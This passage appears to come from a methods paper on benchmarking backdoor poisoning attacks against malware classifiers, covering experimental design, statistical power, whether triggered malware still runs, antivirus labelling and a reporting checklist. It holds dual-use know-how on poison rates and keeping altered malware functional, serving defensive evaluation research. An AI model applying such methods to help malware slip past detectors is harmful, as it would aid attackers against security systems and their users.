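|---|---|
| Attack | A, B and C |
| Representation | Hand-built features with LightGBM; raw bytes with MalConv |
| Dataset | Windows programs from two different periods |
| Attacker | Can inspect the victim model; can only train a surrogate |
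| Poison rate | 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the whole training set |

Each training set has 200,000 files, so the poison rates correspond to 60, 200, 600 and 2,000 files. All three attacks use the same tool for altering programs, and the victim always trains from scratch.

A factorial design tests every combination of levels, so this one has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 96 combinations. The team also needs four kinds of clean model for comparison, because clean models depend only on the representation and the dataset. With r runs of each, the study trains 100r models.

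This table shows what different numbers of runs would achieve if every combination varied as much as the two selectors on EMBER 2018:

| Runs per combination | Poisoned models | Clean models | Gap detectable in one condition | Gap detectable in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 288 | 12 | 25.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 960 | 40 | 14.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 31 | 2,976 | 124 | 8.0 points | 1.4 points |

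"Detectable" again means with 80% power at the 5% level. The overall average is more precise because each attack appears in 32 conditions and the average uses every run. With 10 runs and one hour per model, the study would take about 42 days on one machine. Tuning would add another 480 models to train if the team tries 20 settings per attack for each combination of representation, dataset and attacker.

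The design changes the representation and the model together, so it can't separate their effects. Adding a neural network that takes the hand-built features as input would help, but would raise the number of combinations from 96 to 144.

### Reading the results

The main effect of choosing A over B is the difference between their average success rates across all conditions. To measure an interaction, the team calculates how much that difference changes between two conditions:

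interaction = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

Here the numbers 1 and 2 stand for two levels of one factor, such as the two attackers. Suppose the study produced these averages over the representations, datasets and poison rates:

| Success rate | Attacker can inspect the model | Attacker trains a surrogate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Attack B | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Attack C | 60% | 30% | 45% |

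B beats A by 5 points on average, but A is 15 points ahead when the attacker can inspect the model and 25 points behind otherwise, so the interaction is 15 − (−25) = 40 points. Calling B the best attack would mislead anyone testing a defence against an attacker who can inspect the model. C is behind in both columns, though the team would still have to check whether it leads on one of the datasets or at one of the poison rates.

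Published results contain a similar case. In the experiments that Severi and colleagues reported in 2020, a different strategy came first at each of the three smallest trigger sizes. These are five-run averages for LightGBM with 1,500 poisoned files, with the strongest strategy at each trigger size in bold:

| Triggered malware still detected | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
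| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | 65.9% | **30.9%** | 2.5% | 33.1% |
| Independent, MinPopulation | **62.3%** | 32.0% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| Combined | 63.3% | 49.5% | **0.8%** | 37.9% |

MinPopulation has the best average by 0.2 points, although it came first at only one trigger size. The paper does not report how much the runs varied, so most of these differences could be due to chance, though the Combined strategy's deficit of more than 17 points at 8 features is probably real. The average also weights the three trigger sizes equally, which makes sense only if the reader cares about them equally.

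Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure success. Suppose a change raises one attack's success rate from 50% to 75% and another's from 90% to 96.4%. The first gains 25 points and the second about 6, but the odds of success triple for both. A team would therefore report an interaction if it measured in points but not if it measured in odds. If a change reverses which attack is ahead, the interaction appears on both scales.

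Comparing three attacks in pairs under 32 conditions gives 96 comparisons. Even if the attacks were equally strong everywhere, about five of those comparisons would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. The team should therefore choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat surprising results in single conditions as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

The team could reasonably name an overall winner if one attack is clearly ahead on average and the results rule out an important lead for any rival in the conditions the question covers. With three runs per combination, the results often could not rule out a reversal of 20 points. In that case, the team could report which attack had the highest average but should not call it the strongest in general.

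### Checking that the files still work

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if malware still works after the trigger is added, but researchers often test this poorly. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on Android classifiers and separates smoke tests from runtime tests. In a smoke test, researchers check that they can repackage the altered app and, usually, that it installs without errors. They do not run it, so they cannot know whether it still behaves maliciously. In a runtime test, they run the app and watch for crashes or changes in behaviour.

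Attacks differ greatly in how often the altered malware keeps its behaviour. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) compared the system calls that Windows malware made before and after alteration. Fewer than half of the files altered by one earlier attack kept their behaviour, against over 91% for the paper's own attack. These were evasion attacks, but the same check applies to malware that carries a backdoor trigger.

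An altered program can also appear to fail when it still works, because malware does not always behave the same way twice. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered file five times, found that 89% of the files kept their function, and suggests that some of the remaining differences came from this natural variation. Unaltered files therefore need the same test. When Severi and colleagues ran 100 original malware files in a sandbox, 7 already appeared benign. They could add the LightGBM trigger to about 77 of the 100, and 30 of those then appeared benign. At the original rate, about 5 of the 30 would have appeared benign without the trigger.

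Listing the causes of failure helps readers judge whether a better tool could prevent the failures. *PhantomCall* (2026) separates the 54 altered programs whose behaviour changed from the 22 that stopped almost immediately. Of the 54, 51 contained the functions a program needs to read its own file. The researchers suspect that these programs looked for data at fixed positions and that the alteration had moved the data. Only 7 of the 22 showed a similar sign, so those failures probably had another cause.

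To include these failures in the comparison, the experimenter can calculate

usable success = share of files that accept the trigger × share of those that still work × share of those that the poisoned model misses

Suppose only 47% of the malware files can carry attack A's trigger and still work, and 95% of those fool the model. With attack B, 90% of the files remain usable, and 80% of those fool the model. Of all the malware files, about 45% work and fool the model under A, compared with 72% under B. Dropping the unusable files from the test would hide B's advantage. An attacker who can choose freely among many malware files may still prefer A, so the study should report the success rate on working files and on all files.

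Researchers also need to check the labels of poisoned benign programs and name the antivirus engines, their versions and the scan dates. Yang and colleagues obtained quite different poisoning results with labels from Microsoft Defender than with labels from 13 engines, so a claim that the files kept their labels means little without those details. If a poisoned file's label changes, researchers should add the file to the training set with the new label, or leave it out if the company's labelling rule would exclude it.

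### Obstacles and possible solutions

The most basic obstacle is that some datasets, such as EMBER, contain only features, so researchers must find a program's original file before they can add a trigger to it. Dolejš and colleagues worked around this by combining EMBER2024 with a separate collection of raw programs, from which they extracted the same features. The raw collection held 104,866 files after they removed near-duplicates. They also set details such as timestamps to zero so these wouldn't distort the combined data.

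However, all the altered programs then come from one of the two sources, and Arp and colleagues warn that mixing incompatible sources often causes bias. The researchers could check for this by training a classifier to tell which source a benign file came from. If it succeeds easily, the victim model may recognise the poison by its source instead of its trigger.

Raw benign files are hard to publish because many are commercial programs whose licences let researchers use them but not redistribute them. A team can instead publish each file's hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents, so that others with access to the same file can confirm they have it, but some files will disappear over time. A team can also use freely licensed software, which it can redistribute, but the benign class will then look less like the programs on customers' machines. Alternatively, one institution can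 keep the files and run other teams' attacks on them.

Antivirus services may limit how many files a researcher can submit. At the highest poison rate, the worked study needs 2,000 poisoned files for each of 24 combinations of attack, representation, dataset and attacker, or 48,000 files for a single run. Scanning them all with 13 engines would take 624,000 scans. A random sample of 400 files from each combination would estimate the share of files that keep their labels to within about 5 points and reduce the total to 124,800 scans. Running the engines locally, as Yang and colleagues did, also avoids putting poisoned files into public feeds, although a local engine may not give the same verdict as an online service.

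Companies rarely publish their pipelines, so the results of a fair test on open pipelines may not hold for a commercial product. Evertz and colleagues describe a similar error in research on language models, where researchers test one model and draw conclusions about another. They found it in more than 20% of the papers they reviewed. For malware, outside researchers could give a company a packaged version of the test and ask it to publish only the ranking of the attacks and the approximate gaps between them. This would keep the pipeline private, but readers would have to trust the company's account. Until companies agree to this, researchers should limit their claims to the pipelines they tested.

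Releasing attack code could help criminals, but withholding it makes the results harder to check. Researchers can publish the code that splits the data, trains the models and calculates the scores, since it contains no attack, along with every setting and the results of every run. They can then give the code that alters files to an independent team, which reruns the attack and reports whether it obtained similar results. This is slower than open release, and fewer people can check the attack code for mistakes.

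Poorly tuned baselines can make a new attack look better than it is. Equal tuning helps, but researchers usually know their own attack far better than anyone else's. They should first reproduce the older attack's published result under its original conditions, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did for images, and invite its developers to suggest settings. Some attacks will be too complicated for this. Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench, for example, leaves out methods that depend on too many settings or give unstable results. This is practical, but it means that a benchmark can only identify the best attack among those that other people could reproduce.

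Researchers gradually learn which attacks do well on a popular benchmark. Arp and colleagues point out that methods developed on well-known data indirectly use knowledge of the test files, and recommend adding more recent data. Benchmark organisers could also keep one dataset secret, limit the number of submissions and replace the secret files each year. They would have to rerun the older attacks on each new set, because otherwise attacks might appear to improve only because the new files were easier to poison.

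### What to report

The following table lists the details a reader needs to interpret a success rate or repeat the experiment. Most of them fit in a one-page appendix, and longer lists can go in a separate file.

| Item | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The attacker's goal, the main measure, the smallest gap that matters and the date of the plan |
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows about the features, model and training data |
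| Attacker's access | Number of queries, type of answer, control over labels and permitted changes to files |
| Files | Hashes, sources, dates, formats, size limits, malware families and class balance |
| Labels | Antivirus engines, versions, scan dates and the rule for each class |
| Split and duplicates | Dates of the training, validation and test files, and the method for removing duplicates |
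| Pre-processing | Extractor and version, hashing, selection and scaling, and the files used to fit each step |
| Victim | Model, settings, and whether it trains from scratch or fine-tunes |
| Poison budget | Number of files, and their share of the whole training set, of their labelled class and of any fine-tuning set |
| Trigger or alteration | Size in its own unit, and the share of clean training files that already contain the trigger |
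| Tuning | Number of settings tried for each attack, files used, and whether older results were reproduced |
| Runs | Number of runs, what changed between them, every result, and the formula for the standard deviation |
| Threshold | How the team set it, the target and measured false positive rates, and the number of benign test files |
| Attack success | Numerator and denominator, and the clean model's verdicts on the same altered files |
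| Ordinary performance | Recall and false positives before and after poisoning, on files without a trigger |
| Working files | Number attempted, altered and still working, with causes of failure and results for unaltered files |
| Label check | Share of poisoned files that received the intended label, for each engine and for the full labelling rule |
| Defences | Poisoned and clean files removed, and attack success after retraining |
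| Other conditions | Every planned condition, including those that were unfavourable or that the team did not finish |
| Access to materials | What is public, what is available on request, and the reason for withholding anything else |
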